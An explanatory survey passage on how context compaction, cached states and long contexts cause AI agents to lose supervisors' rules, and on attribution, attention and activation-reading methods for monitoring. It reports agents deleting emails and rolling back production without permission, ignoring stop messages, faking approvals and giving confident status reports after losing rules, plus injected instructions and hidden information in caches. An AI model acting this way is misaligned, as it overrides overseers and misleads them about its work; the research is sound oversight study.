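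Their other experiment gives stronger evidence. They hid a random five-digit passcode in a block of reasoning, then trained a small classifier to recover it from the cached states of the block's summary, whose text had nothing to do with the passcode. The classifier got 65% of the digits right for the smaller of two models and 71% for the larger, against 10% for guessing. With the next summary, which the model wrote after the block had been removed, it got 27% and 23% right. Someone reading either summary would have found no sign of the passcode. The experiment shows that the cached states still held some information about the passcode, but not that the models would ever have used it.

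A supervisor can't fix this by telling the agent to disregard a passage. *KVEraser* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains that such an instruction only competes with the states already in the cache. It also reports that removing the passage's own states and keeping all the others "can fail completely". Its method replaces the passage's states with trained vectors that counteract the passage's influence on the remaining states. This works well in the paper's tests, which included malicious instructions in files that an agent had loaded, but it leaves entries in the cache that correspond to no text.

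In *Budgeted KV-Cache Repair for Evolving Contexts*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) recompute only the passages most relevant to the next question. They gave five models long texts with two values stored under the same name, deleted one value, and asked what remained. After recomputing 2% of the text that followed the deletion, the models answered correctly in 89.6 to 100% of cases. The cached states for the other 98% were left unchanged, so the deleted value might still affect the answer to a different question. *Memory as a cache* (2026) proposes a new model design that makes deletion exact, but existing models would not benefit from it.

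Cached states can also replace a summary. Chai and colleagues store the cached states of old history uncompressed and load the blocks that seem relevant at each step. On a coding benchmark, this raised one open model's success rate from 43.8% with ordinary compaction to 48.4%. Each block comes from a known stretch of text, so a supervisor could use a log of the loaded blocks to see which parts of the history the model had.

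Other researchers have compressed reasoning into gist tokens, which are more opaque. These special tokens stand in for a longer passage, and their content exists only in the cached states. Once the original passage is gone, a supervisor is worse off than an operator holding one of OpenAI's encrypted items, because no key can turn a gist token back into text.

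## What happens to a supervisor's rules when the context is rewritten?

In February 2026, Summer Yue, Director of Alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, gave an open-source agent called OpenClaw access to her email. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that the same routine had worked for weeks on a test inbox. In her real inbox, the agent trashed or archived hundreds of emails without first showing her a plan.

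Willison (2026) reproduced Yue's posts and a screenshot of the chat on his weblog. The agent was running commands with comments such as "Keep looping until we clear everything old". Between 6:00 and 6:03 pm, she asked what was going on, then wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent carried on, and she couldn't stop it from her phone, so she had to run to her Mac mini.

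Yue said that the size of the real inbox had triggered compaction, which lost her instruction. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that when someone on X suggested other instructions had told the agent to be proactive, she replied that she had deleted all the ones she could find but might have missed something. Compaction also doesn't explain why the agent ignored her stop messages, which were new. The harness may have held them back until the agent finished its task, but her posts don't show whether it did.

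### A controlled version of the incident

Yue's instruction was a standing rule, one that governs how the agent works for the whole session. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, tested whether compaction could make an agent break such a rule. They gave an agent running on gpt-oss-120b a mailbox of 460 emails, about 157,000 tokens, and tools to list, read and delete them. They prompted the agent to suggest deletions but not to act until the user said so. The harness compacted the context once it passed 100,000 tokens, using OpenClaw's summary prompt. A scripted user then told the agent to continue but never approved a deletion.

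The researchers took 20 runs up to the compaction and continued each one five times, with a different wording of "keep going" each time. In the resulting 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before the compaction but deleted emails in 30 sessions afterwards.

Only five of the 20 summaries kept the rule. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions that continued without it (37%) and in two of the 25 that still had it (8%). These percentages are rough because they depend on just 20 summaries. One summary turned the request for suggestions into a task of deleting promotional and spam emails, and the agent then deleted ten emails.

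The researchers also restated the rule in the first message after the compaction, keeping the summaries and mailbox the same. The agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. In one case it wrote something resembling an approval itself and then deleted an email. In another it asked for confirmation and called the deletion tool at the same time. A supervisor who notices the compaction and repeats her rule can therefore prevent many of the violations, but some models will break a rule even when it is in their context window.

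This experiment shows that compaction can cause what Yue described, but not that it did in her case. Also, gpt-oss-120b is a 2025 model, and newer models may well write better summaries.

### How often a summary loses the rule

Wang and colleagues measured the loss more broadly with a test called CONPACT. They wrote 15 rules, such as drafting emails without sending them, keeping the user's name out of replies, and using metric units. They added one rule at a time to the first user message of conversations about 100,000 tokens long, taken from ordinary chats, tool-using agents and long research tasks. A model or procedure called a compactor then shortened each conversation, and GPT-5.4 judged whether the rule was still there. A person who judged 50 of the same cases without seeing GPT-5.4's answers agreed with it on all of them.

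On average, 17% of the rules survived. This appears to be the plain mean of eight compactor set-ups on three kinds of conversation, with results ranging from 0% to 98%. Two of the set-ups don't write summaries. One keeps only the last five turns and the other deletes individual tokens, so both predictably lost nearly every rule. Open-weight models that did write summaries kept about 9%. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini kept about 50%, but it was tested on longer conversations and with fewer samples.

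A rule was more likely to survive if the user stated it late. When gpt-oss-120b summarised the tool-use conversations using OpenClaw's prompt, it kept 36% of the rules from the first message, 57% from the middle and 80% from the last message before the compaction. Supervisors tend to give their rules at the start, where rules were least likely to survive. In the same set-up, introducing a rule as "an important constraint" raised survival from 24% to 38%. In a separate test on the chats, repeating the rule also helped, but most of the benefit came from the first ten repetitions.

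Asking the compactor to keep the rules is an obvious remedy, and OpenClaw's prompt already has a heading for constraints and preferences. Wang and colleagues added a much more explicit instruction to another prompt, telling the compactor to preserve every rule for the session. On the ordinary chats, this raised the rules' survival rate from 1% to 25% for gpt-oss-120b and from 3% to 38% for Qwen3. Copying the rules out before compaction works much better but requires changing the harness.

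*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger models on tasks that take hours. One benchmark, ProgramBench, asks an agent to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. The first message contains three rules against cheating: the agent must not copy the original program, must not use the internet, and must write an original implementation. After a compaction, the rules stayed in the context only if the summary restated them.

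On average, 0.92 of the three rules were missing after the first compaction, 1.93 by the tenth and 2.65 by the thirtieth. Once a summary has lost a rule, later summaries can't recover it, but the rise may also partly reflect which models compacted most often. With the threshold at 160,000 tokens, GPT-5.3-Codex compacted about 28 times per run across the benchmarks, and Claude Opus 4.6 about five times. The average summary by GPT-5.3-Codex lacked 2.73 of the three rules, compared with 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 0.51 for Opus. All three models had the same summary prompt, which included an instruction to list constraints "that should persist".

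### Which rules disappear

ProgramBench has the same rules in every run, so it reveals little about which kinds of rule are most at risk. To find out, Salle and colleagues studied 44 real coding sessions with Claude Code. A model extracted 269 constraints that users had stated before a compaction and that still applied, then judged whether the next summary kept each one.

| Kind of constraint | Example | Lost in the next summary |
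|---|---|---|
| Feature requirement | Show a warning under a certain condition | 6.2% |
| Process instruction | Pause for review between phases | 35.9% |
| Scope exclusion | Don't touch a certain file | 36.8% |
| All 269 constraints | | 19% |

The exact figures depend on the judge. When a model from another company was the judge, the overall loss was 24.5% and the two worst categories swapped places, but feature requirements still survived best. Some groups are also small. For example, there were only 39 process instructions, of which 14 disappeared.

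The summaries mostly kept the user's instructions about what to build. They were about six times as likely to lose her instructions about how the agent should work or what it should leave alone, which a supervisor relies on for control. Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary focuses on what it needs to continue the task. It can continue without an instruction to pause for review.

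The consequences of losing each kind also differ. An agent that forgets a feature may find it again in the half-written code or the tests, but usually no file records a request to stop and wait. CONPACT reports a similar pattern, with rules about process surviving least often, although rules about choosing between equally good answers survived comparatively often.

### Why one study finds 17% and another 81%

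Compaction kept 81% of the constraints in the real sessions, nearly five times CONPACT's average. The two studies used different compactors on different material.

| Compactor | Rules and context | Share kept | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models | One test rule in about 100,000 tokens | 0–36%, average 9% | Wang and colleagues |
| GPT-5.4-mini | One test rule in about 220,000 tokens | 7–98%, average 50% | Wang and colleagues |
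| Open-weight models | 126 real rules from GitHub issues, about 104,000 tokens | 21–29% | Wang and colleagues |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Three ProgramBench rules, repeated compaction | 9% | Salle and colleagues |
| GPT-5.4 | Three ProgramBench rules, repeated compaction | 41% | Salle and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Three ProgramBench rules, repeated compaction | 83% | Salle and colleagues |
| Models in Claude Code | 269 constraints from real sessions | 81% | Salle and colleagues |

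(The averages and the ProgramBench shares are calculations from the published results.)

Much of the gap seems to come from which model writes the summary. On ProgramBench, with the same harness, prompt and rules, the share of rules kept varied from 9% to 83% across models, a range that includes both headline figures.

The rules also differed. CONPACT's rules are unrelated to the conversations around them, so a model summarising a long research task has little reason to think a request for metric units is important. The ordinary chats were even harder, because the researchers built each one from an average of 128 separate conversations. In the real coding sessions, over a third of the constraints were feature requirements, which are easy to keep. Counting only process instructions and scope exclusions, about 64% survived.

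People had written the rules from GitHub issues for real work, and the agents had them in context while doing that work, but the open-weight compactors still kept less than 30% of them. This suggests that artificial rules aren't the main reason for CONPACT's low average. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the researchers found these rules by searching for phrases such as "do not" and "must not", and prohibitions may be harder for compactors to keep than most constraints.

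The judges also applied different standards. CONPACT required the summary to state the rule, even if only in a paraphrase, while in the real sessions the summary only had to clearly imply it.

For someone supervising a good current coding agent, the 81% figure is probably the better guide. It still means that a single compaction loses more than a third of the process and scope instructions, and a long session can have many compactions.

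### When a missing rule leads to a violation

A missing rule does no harm until the agent is about to do something the rule forbids. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tests this situation with a benchmark called ConstraintRot. Each episode begins with a rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company, and continues with harmless work. The agent then receives a request that would break the rule, such as emailing a contract to an outside lawyer. A program checks the agent's tool call for the forbidden effect.

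The main experiment had 1,323 episodes across seven models, including 189 with the rule in full view and 189 after an ordinary compaction. With the rule in view, no model broke it. After compaction, the models broke it in 30% of episodes, ranging from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. With no rule at all, the models did what the rule would have forbidden 47% of the time, so compaction undid almost two thirds of the rule's effect.

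Violations occurred in 0% of the episodes where the summary kept the rule and 38% of those where it didn't. These figures include episodes where Chen had added bulky or hostile text to the history. A separate check of 81 compaction episodes, in which three models voted on whether the rule had survived, gave violation rates of 0% and 40%.

Chen also had three models write summaries for one another, and the violation rates (from 15 episodes per combination) were as follows.

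| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek acting | GLM acting | Claude acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

Averaged across the agents, the violation rate was 9% with GLM's summaries and 60% with DeepSeek's. Averaged across the compactors, it was 29% with Claude as the agent and 55% with DeepSeek. The choice of compactor therefore mattered about twice as much as the choice of agent. GLM looked very safe when it worked from its own summaries, but it broke the rule in more than half of the episodes when it worked from DeepSeek's. An operator who picks a safe model for the task and a cheap one for the summaries could easily lose the benefit of the safe one.

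Compaction most affected rules specific to an organisation, such as a spending limit or a required channel for status reports. Violations of these rose from 0% to 50%, while violations of general safety rules rose only to 6%. Models tend to refuse to disclose a customer's social security number even without being told to, but they can follow a $100 spending limit only if it is in the context. Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points when a user had stated a rule, but did not raise them when the same rule was in the system message, which the harness kept word for word.

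ConstraintRot's compactions were severe. With a limit of 300 words, the summary kept the rule 88% of the time and the violation rate was 7%. With a limit of 15 words, the summary kept the rule 23% of the time and the violation rate was 28%. Coding agents usually have room for longer summaries, so a single compaction would probably do less damage. However, repeating the compaction four times raised violations to 78%. Chen also tried the summariser from LangMem, a library for managing an agent's memory. With that summariser, DeepSeek broke the rule in 95% of episodes and GLM in 70%, with 20 episodes for each model.

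Shortening the context could also make agents careless for reasons unrelated to the missing rule. Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Boundary*, tested this by running five models on four simulated business tasks under three conditions, with 100 runs in each. The agents took an unauthorised action in 0% of runs with the full context, 0% with a summary that kept the rules, and 87% with a summary that omitted them.

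In one of these tasks, the user asked the agent to inspect a failed software deployment and prepare a plan for rolling it back. The rules barred the agent from carrying out the rollback and required it to wait for the release owner if a preliminary check failed. The check failed. The summary without the rules described the objective as recovering the production service and noted that a direct rollback was available, so the agent rolled production back. When the summary had the same objective but kept the rules, the agent asked the release owner for permission.

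An engineer who knew only what was in the first summary might well have done the same. The summary had lost the prohibition and made the task sound broader, much like the summary that changed suggesting deletions into deleting. Ying and colleagues decided what these summaries left out, so the 87% doesn't measure how often real compactors make this mistake. They also chose four tasks with high violation rates from a set of ten. Across all ten, the violation rate without the rules was 62%, ranging from 30% for the most cautious model to 92% for the least cautious. Some models ask for approval even when nothing in their context tells them to.

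In another experiment, with six other tasks, the researchers varied whether the agent had a tool it could use to break the rule. Agents with the tool broke the rule in 55% of runs when it was missing, compared with 9% when the rules were intact. There were no violations when the agent lacked both the rule and the tool.

This may explain why the link is much harder to detect in ordinary work. Salle and colleagues found that after each ProgramBench compaction, agents broke 0.6% of the rules that the latest summary had dropped and 0.3% of those it had kept. In the real coding sessions, agents violated 7 of the 24 dropped constraints that came up again (29%) and 26 of the 137 kept ones (19%). Either difference could easily be chance. Half of the dropped constraints that the researchers checked never came up again. Compaction also did not cause most of the cheating by Claude Opus 4.6, since 10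 of its 12 runs that broke a ProgramBench rule did so before the first compaction.

Tests that confront the agent with a forbidden action therefore give strong evidence that losing a rule causes violations, but the evidence for everyday sessions is still weak. The weak everyday evidence offers little reassurance to a supervisor whose rule exists for a rare but serious case, such as deleting a production database.

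### Why good results can hide the loss

Supervisors often judge an agent by whether it gets the work done, and compaction can look harmless by that measure. Salle and colleagues varied the compaction threshold between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens on three benchmarks. Task scores barely changed for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which have windows of about a million tokens, even though GPT-5.4 compacted about 15 times per run at the lowest threshold and about twice at the highest. The older GPT-5.3-Codex was more sensitive. Its score on PaperBench, which involves reproducing machine-learning research, was 0.38 at the lowest threshold and about 0.60 from 260,000 tokens upwards.

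The benchmarks have a fixed goal, and the agent saves its progress in files. After a compaction, it can read the code and run the tests to work out what remains. The rules against cheating are not in those files, and an ordinary test score doesn't fall when the summary omits those rules.

The researchers therefore rescored the runs on two of the benchmarks, giving zero to any run that broke a rule. The original scores stayed within 0.07 of the average for the task, regardless of the number of compactions. The new scores fell from 0.03 below the average in runs without compaction to 0.28 below it in runs with 32 or more. Runs with many compactions are also long, which gives the model more chances to break a rule, so the decline may not be due to compaction. But the comparison does show that scores can stay steady while a growing share of runs break the rules.

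The agent's progress reports may not reveal the loss either. Ying and colleagues found that agents' status messages stayed confident and on topic after the agents had lost the rules. In one run, the agent was supposed to get the user's confirmation before publishing a software release. It reported that the release was on hold, then published it on the next turn. An agent that has lost the instruction to ask first stops asking, and a supervisor could easily mistake this for smooth progress.

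### Would a larger window solve the problem?

If compaction removes the rules, a window large enough to avoid it should protect them, at least for work that fits in the window. With a million-token window and the same 90% threshold, the worked session would reach its first compaction after 354 steps instead of 66, and many sessions would be over by then. When Salle and colleagues raised the threshold from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens, the average number of compactions fell from 28 to fewer than one for GPT-5.3-Codex, and from five to fewer than one for Opus. They didn't test higher thresholds on the million-token models because those models would rarely have compacted.

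But operators don't always use the whole window, because a long context makes every step more expensive. Chen cites reports of compaction at as little as 5,000 to 20,000 tokens. The advertised window can also be larger than the usable one. Wang and colleagues wanted to test GPT-5.4-mini close to its stated limit of 400,000 tokens, but OpenAI's service rejected some requests of around 250,000. (Part of the window may have been reserved for the output.)

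A larger window also gives the compactor more text to condense when it runs. Wang and colleagues found that the length of the summary hardly changed between conversations of 10,000 and 100,000 tokens. In the tool-use conversations, the best open-weight result fell from about 90% of rules kept at 10,000 tokens to 36% at 100,000. The trend is not encouraging, though none of these studies measured the loss at a million tokens, and a frontier model would probably start from a higher level.

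Compacting early and often isn't clearly better. If each compaction had a separate 90% chance of keeping the rule, the chance that it survived ten of them would be

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%,

about the same as for a single compaction at 100,000 tokens. In reality the chances are unlikely to be independent, since a rule that has made it into one summary might be easier to keep in the next. Wang and colleagues measured single compactions only, so they can't say which policy is safer over a whole session.

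Even without compaction, the model may not follow a rule that it received 100,000 tokens earlier. Wang and colleagues gave gpt-oss-120b whole conversations, followed by a request to which one of six rules applied. It complied in 73% of the answers that the judge could classify. With an ordinary summary instead of the full history, compliance was 32%, hardly better than the 28% for conversations that had never contained the rule. When the rule came after a summary, just before the request, compliance was 99.7%.

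## If the text is visible, can a supervisor tell which parts the model is using?

Wang and colleagues' last test showed that a model can break a rule that is still in its context. A supervisor who could see all of the active context would have found the rule there, but to tell whether the rule had any effect, she would also need to know what the model would have done without it.

### Uneven use of a long context

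*Lost in the Middle* (2023) made this problem widely known. In its experiments, models had to answer a question from a set of similar documents, and the position of the document containing the answer varied. Accuracy was lowest when the answer was in the middle and higher when it was near the beginning or end, as *Lost in the Middle, and In-Between* (2024) recounts. Accuracy followed the same pattern when models had to look up one value in a long file of labelled values.

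*HELMET* (2024), a later test with inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, found instead that most models did best with the most recent text. On long inputs, they often did worse with a fact at the start, where supervisors tend to give their rules, than with one in the middle.

In 2025, Chroma's *Context Rot* tested 18 models with 11 positions and eight input lengths. It kept the question and the relevant sentence the same and added only irrelevant text, so any drop in accuracy came from the length. Position made no notable difference on this task, but the models became less accurate as the input grew. (Chroma sells a search database for AI applications, so it benefits if long contexts work badly, but it also published its code.)

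Accuracy fell faster when the relevant sentence was less similar in meaning to the question. Even one near-match in the text also lowered accuracy, and four lowered it further. For example, one question asked for the best writing advice from a college classmate, and the near-match gave advice from a college professor. An agent's context contains many near-matches, such as three versions of the same file or a rule and a later exception to it.

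Newer models are much better at finding text in long contexts. In one demanding test, eight similar requests are hidden in a long conversation and the model must retrieve a particular one. According to the blog post *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76% at a million tokens in March 2026, and GPT-5.4 scored 36.6% between 512,000 and a million. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% in that range on what appears to be the same test. Based on this result, Willison suggested that OpenAI may have solved one of the main problems with long contexts.

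However, an agent also has to track things that change. Suppose the supervisor permits deletions at step 20 and withdraws the permission at step 45. The model needs to find both messages and work out which one applies. *LEAPS* (2026) tested this kind of state tracking, along with learning patterns from the context, on 30 models, using contexts of up to 512,000 tokens. Performance on both tasks fell significantly as the context got longer, even though some of the models score similarly on recall tests. *LEAPS* included GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 but not Astra, so it's unclear how far Astra's gains extend beyond recall.

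Other tests also found that recall scores can be too reassuring. In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026), frontier models did well on several basic tasks at about 128,000 tokens, but their scores fell sharply as the tasks got harder. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared 26 models at 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. All of them did worse at the longer length, by a median of 10.4 percentage points, and most became more likely to invent answers about things that weren't in the documents.

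The decline can also be sudden. *ATLAS* (2026) tested 26 models at context lengths from 8,000 to a million tokens. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 declined gradually, but GLM-4.7's score fell from 30.1 points at 128,000 tokens to 7.0 at 256,000. So a supervisor who has watched an agent work reliably for two hours may have little evidence about how it will behave in the third.

### Prohibitions that fade while still in the context

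These benchmarks mostly test whether a model can answer questions. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) tested whether models keep following rules. In each simulated session, a model helped debug a web application. At turn 2, it read a policy file with eight formatting rules. Three required something, such as an incident number in every reply, and five prohibited something, such as bullet points. At a turn between 5 and 25, the user asked for a detailed summary of the incident, and a program checked the reply against the rules.

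The study covers 12 models and 4,416 trials, but it gives results over time for individual rules in only four models. The table shows how often those four models followed three of the rules at turn 5 and turn 25.

| Model | No bullet points | Include the incident number | End with an audit tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 73% → 20% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 60% → 10% | 100% → 100% | 47% → 33% |
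| Nemotron Super 120B | 77% → 63% | 37% → 100% | 43% → 87% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |

By turn 16, Mistral followed the rule against bullet points in only 33% of replies, but it still included the incident number in every one. A supervisor who took the incident number as a sign that the agent was following the policy would have been wrong about two thirds of the time.

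Qwen omitted the required audit tag more than half the time, even as early as turn 5. Mistral also became worse at avoiding code blocks, but it followed the other three prohibitions at least 87% of the time throughout. Gemma rarely broke any rule. The evidence therefore shows only that some models stop following some prohibitions as a session gets longer, which is narrower than the title's claim.

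Gamage suggests that as the context grows, the policy gets less of the model's attention. In one result that fits this explanation well, adding 20 long tool definitions, about 10,000 tokens, lowered compliance with the bullet-point rule at turn 5 from 73% to 50% for Mistral and from 60% to 10% for Qwen. The number of turns was the same, so the extra text must have caused the drop.

But Gamage acknowledges that the model's own replies may also explain part of the decline. Each reply with an incident number or bullet points gives the model an example to copy. Gamage had no access to the attention weights and presents the attention explanation as a hypothesis.

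It's also unclear how far the results apply to safety rules. The prohibitions were all about formatting, and the models read them in a file rather than in the system prompt, so they may have treated them as less binding. The paper recommends repeating the rules before compliance falls below half, which would be about turn 7 for Qwen and turn 10 for Mistral. It didn't test this in any of its three conditions, although Wang and colleagues got almost full compliance by placing a rule just before the request.

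### Measuring influence by removing text

A more direct test of whether a passage mattered is to remove it and see whether the output becomes less likely. Researchers call this context attribution. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) introduces a version that removes many passages at once.

The method first divides the context into pieces, usually sentences. It then makes a number of copies of the context, each missing a random selection of pieces, on average half of them. For each copy, it calculates the probability *p* that the model would have produced its original output, and converts this into log-odds:

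log-odds = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

Log-odds have no upper or lower limit, which makes them easier to model than probabilities. The method fits a linear model that predicts the log-odds based on which pieces were present. The linear model's weight for each piece is that piece's attribution score.

Suppose in the worked session, before any compaction, the agent asks for permission to delete the test-data directory. Passage A is the supervisor's rule from step 3, "ask before deleting". Passage B is the file listing from step 12, which shows that another project uses the directory. The supervisor wants to know which passage led the agent to ask.

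| Passages in the context | Log-odds that the agent asks | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 3.0 | 95% |
| B only | 0.5 | 62% |
| A only | 2.8 | 94% |
| Neither | 0.4 | 60% |

Removing A lowers the score by 2.5 when B is present and by 2.4 when it isn't, so A's average effect is 2.45. Removing B lowers the score by 0.2 or 0.1, for an average of 0.15. The fitted model is

log-odds = 0.375 + 2.45*A* + 0.15*B*,

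where each letter is 1 if the passage is present and 0 if it's missing. This matches all four scores to within 0.025.

The agent asked mainly because of the rule, and the listing hardly mattered. The supervisor might otherwise have assumed that the agent had noticed the other project and would be careful without the rule. If she withdrew the rule, the probability of the agent asking would fall to 62%.

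With two passages, the method can try every combination, but with 100 there are far too many. ContextCite limits the number of tests by assuming that only a few pieces matter. It fits the linear model with Lasso, which pushes small weights to zero (in the example, it might well drop B). In one case, 32 copies were enough for a context of 98 sentences.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on two small models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, using news articles, Wikipedia articles and questions that draw on several documents. Removing the pieces of context that ContextCite scored highest lowered the probability of the output more than removing pieces chosen by other methods. They also planted malicious instructions in the context. When an instruction changed the output, ContextCite ranked it as the most influential piece over 95% of the time. An auditor could use this to find the sentence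 on a web page that hijacked an agent.

### The cost at long lengths

Just before the compaction in the worked session, the context holds 180,000 tokens. Testing 32 copies, each missing about half the history, would take about 3.1 million input tokens. At Claude Fable 5.2's price of $8 per million uncached tokens, explaining one action would cost about $25, while the input for the step itself costs around 6 cents with a cache. If the context had 6,750 sentences of 20 words each, removing one sentence at a time would cost nearly $10,000 before any savings from caching.

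These prices are also hypothetical, because the method needs the probability of a fixed output, which providers of closed models generally don't give customers. An operator would instead have to run each copy many times and count how often the agent did the same thing.

Newer methods try to reduce the computation:

- *AttriBoT* (2024) approximates the removal of one piece at a time. It can score large sections before the sentences within them, or use a smaller model as a stand-in, though smaller stand-ins gave less faithful scores.
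- Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Attributing Response to Context*, compare the model's output probabilities with and without each sentence. Their method needs no linear model or extra training, but it still needs a run for every sentence.
- *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) does most of the work in advance. It learns from removal tests how to predict a passage's effect from the model's attention weights, and can then score new outputs without further removals.

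An operator can also save money by using larger pieces. Treating each of the 66 steps as one piece would show whether the agent relied on step 12, but not which line of the listing mattered.

### How repeated passages mislead the tests

Removal tests can miss a passage's influence when the context contains the same information twice. Suppose the supervisor states her rule at step 3 and again at step 40, and either message alone is enough to make the agent ask. Removing one message has no effect because the other remains, so a test that removes one piece at a time would score both at zero.

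ContextCite copes better because some of its copies lack both messages. If removing both lowers the log-odds by 2.5, each message gets a weight of 1.25. But the weight shrinks quickly as the number of repetitions grows, since a message only matters in the copies that happen to lack all the others. With *k* repetitions, the weight is

2.5 / 2^(*k* − 1),

or about 0.16 for five repetitions. That is almost the same as the score of the nearly irrelevant file listing in the example, and Lasso might reduce it to zero. A supervisor who conscientiously repeats her rule could thus end up with a report that it had no influence.

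This kind of repetition is common even in ordinary documents. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) examined 145 questions that each seemed to depend on a single page and found a second copy of the relevant fact for 30 of them. It also examined a method that uses removal to select questions with one clear source. The method kept 68% of the questions without a second copy but only 37% of those with one, so a benchmark built this way would contain too few of the difficult cases.

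The problem is probably worse in agent sessions, because the model restates instructions in its reasoning, progress updates and notes, and each restatement can preserve the effect of the original. The best solution is to remove all the copies together, but the operator has to find them first and can't find any that are in encrypted reasoning.

Compaction causes a different problem. If the agent acts on a line in a summary, attribution will point to that line, but the supervisor still won't know which events the line came from. *The Attribution-Compression Frontier in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes the same problem in systems that summarise search results before passing them to a model. A citation can point to the summariser's text, with no link to the source. One method tested in the paper merges near-duplicate sentences and cites every original in the group, which would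 also help with repeated rules.

### Why attention weights are weak evidence

Attention weights seem to offer a much easier way to tell which parts of the text a model is using. Language models contain many attention heads, small components that copy information from earlier positions in the text. Each head gives every earlier token a weight. High weights on a passage may suggest that the model relied on it, but they don't prove it.

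But an attention weight shows only how much a head copied from a position, and later parts of the model may not use what it copied. The copied information may also have reached that position from elsewhere. In Kontonis and colleagues' passcode experiment, heads that attended to the summary could have been copying information that came from the deleted text.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues averaged the attention weights over all heads and summed them for each sentence. This simple method came close to ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini. A supervisor could find out which kind of model she has only by running removal tests, and then she would no longer need the raw weights. The weights do contain useful information, but extracting it takes calibration like that in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*.

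### Reading the model's internal activations

Other methods measure activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. They can show what the model has inferred from a passage, even if that inference isn't written anywhere in the context.

In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024), researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of an open Llama 2 chatbot. A panel beside the chat showed the model's current estimates. When users changed an estimate, the model's answers changed too, which is evidence that the model was using this information. People who tried the dashboard said it helped them notice biased answers.

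A supervisor could learn from such a panel why two customers got different answers to the same question, even if neither had mentioned their income. But a probe detects only what developers trained it to detect. Someone supervising a coding agent would rather know whether the model treats a deletion as approved, and developers would have to build and test a probe for that. A probe can also detect information that the model encodes but doesn't use.

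Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, developed a method at Anthropic that doesn't need a separate probe for each concept. At every token, a model keeps a list of numbers that it updates layer by layer, and the final version determines the next token. The researchers measured how small changes at each layer affect the final layer, at the same token and later ones, and averaged the result over 1,000 texts. This gives one matrix *J* for each layer. To read the activations *h* at that layer, they calculate

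softmax(*W* · norm(*J* *h*)),

where norm rescales the numbers, *W* is the model's own matrix for turning activations into word scores, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of words that the activations make the model more likely to produce, now or later. They call the method the Jacobian lens, or J-lens.

To check that these words affect the model's answers, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" ranked high in the J-lens just before the answer. When they replaced the activation pattern for "soccer" with the one for "rugby", the model answered "Rugby". Across 14 categories, such swaps put the new word among the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials.

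The researchers also split the model's representation of each concept into the part the J-lens can read and the rest. The readable part accounted for only 6 to 7% of the variation. Swapping that part put the new word in the top five in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest. The J-lens therefore seems to capture most of what the model can report but only a small part of what it computes.

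An auditing program gave Claude Opus 4.5 fabricated search results claiming that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. The model left them out of its reply and described invented research progress instead. A supervisor reading the reply might have concluded that the search results had no effect. However, the J-lens at those results showed words such as "fake", "injection" and "fraud". Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the model left the results out because it had identified them as an attack.

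A supervisor can learn much less from a word's absence from the J-lens readout, because the model can use information that the J-lens doesn't show. In another test, the model read a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. When asked to continue the passage, it produced an adjective, but the word "adjective" didn't appear in the readout. That word appeared only when the question asked for the part of speech.

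The readout also covers very little at a time. While the model read a list of 80 unrelated words, the readout showed only about six of the words read so far at any one time. The file listing from step 12 could be missing from the readout at step 69 and still affect the decision at step 70.

The J-lens also shows only concepts that correspond to a single token, it doesn't show how they relate to each other, and some readouts make no sense even to the researchers. Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic's tests of its own models. Still, the method takes little compute once the matrices exist, so a provider could use it to alert a supervisor when words such as "fake" or "hiding" appear. Customers of closed models can't do this themselves because they have no access to the activations, but operators of open models can. Hugging Face's *J-Space* gives a small example on an open model.

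### Asking the model

The simplest approach is to ask the model why it did something. But the model generates its answer afterward, from a context that now includes the action, so it may construct a plausible justification for what it did.

Gurnee and colleagues showed how easily this can happen. They first established which of two outcomes Sonnet 4.5 preferred, such as improving animal welfare or keeping food cheap, and then began its answer with the option it had rejected. In 88% of cases the model went on to argue for that option, although the J-lens showed an unusually strong "BUT" right after the choice. When they inserted factual errors in the same way, the model corrected them or stopped writing in nearly every case. This suggests that a model's explanation may be less reliable when a decision depended on judgement.

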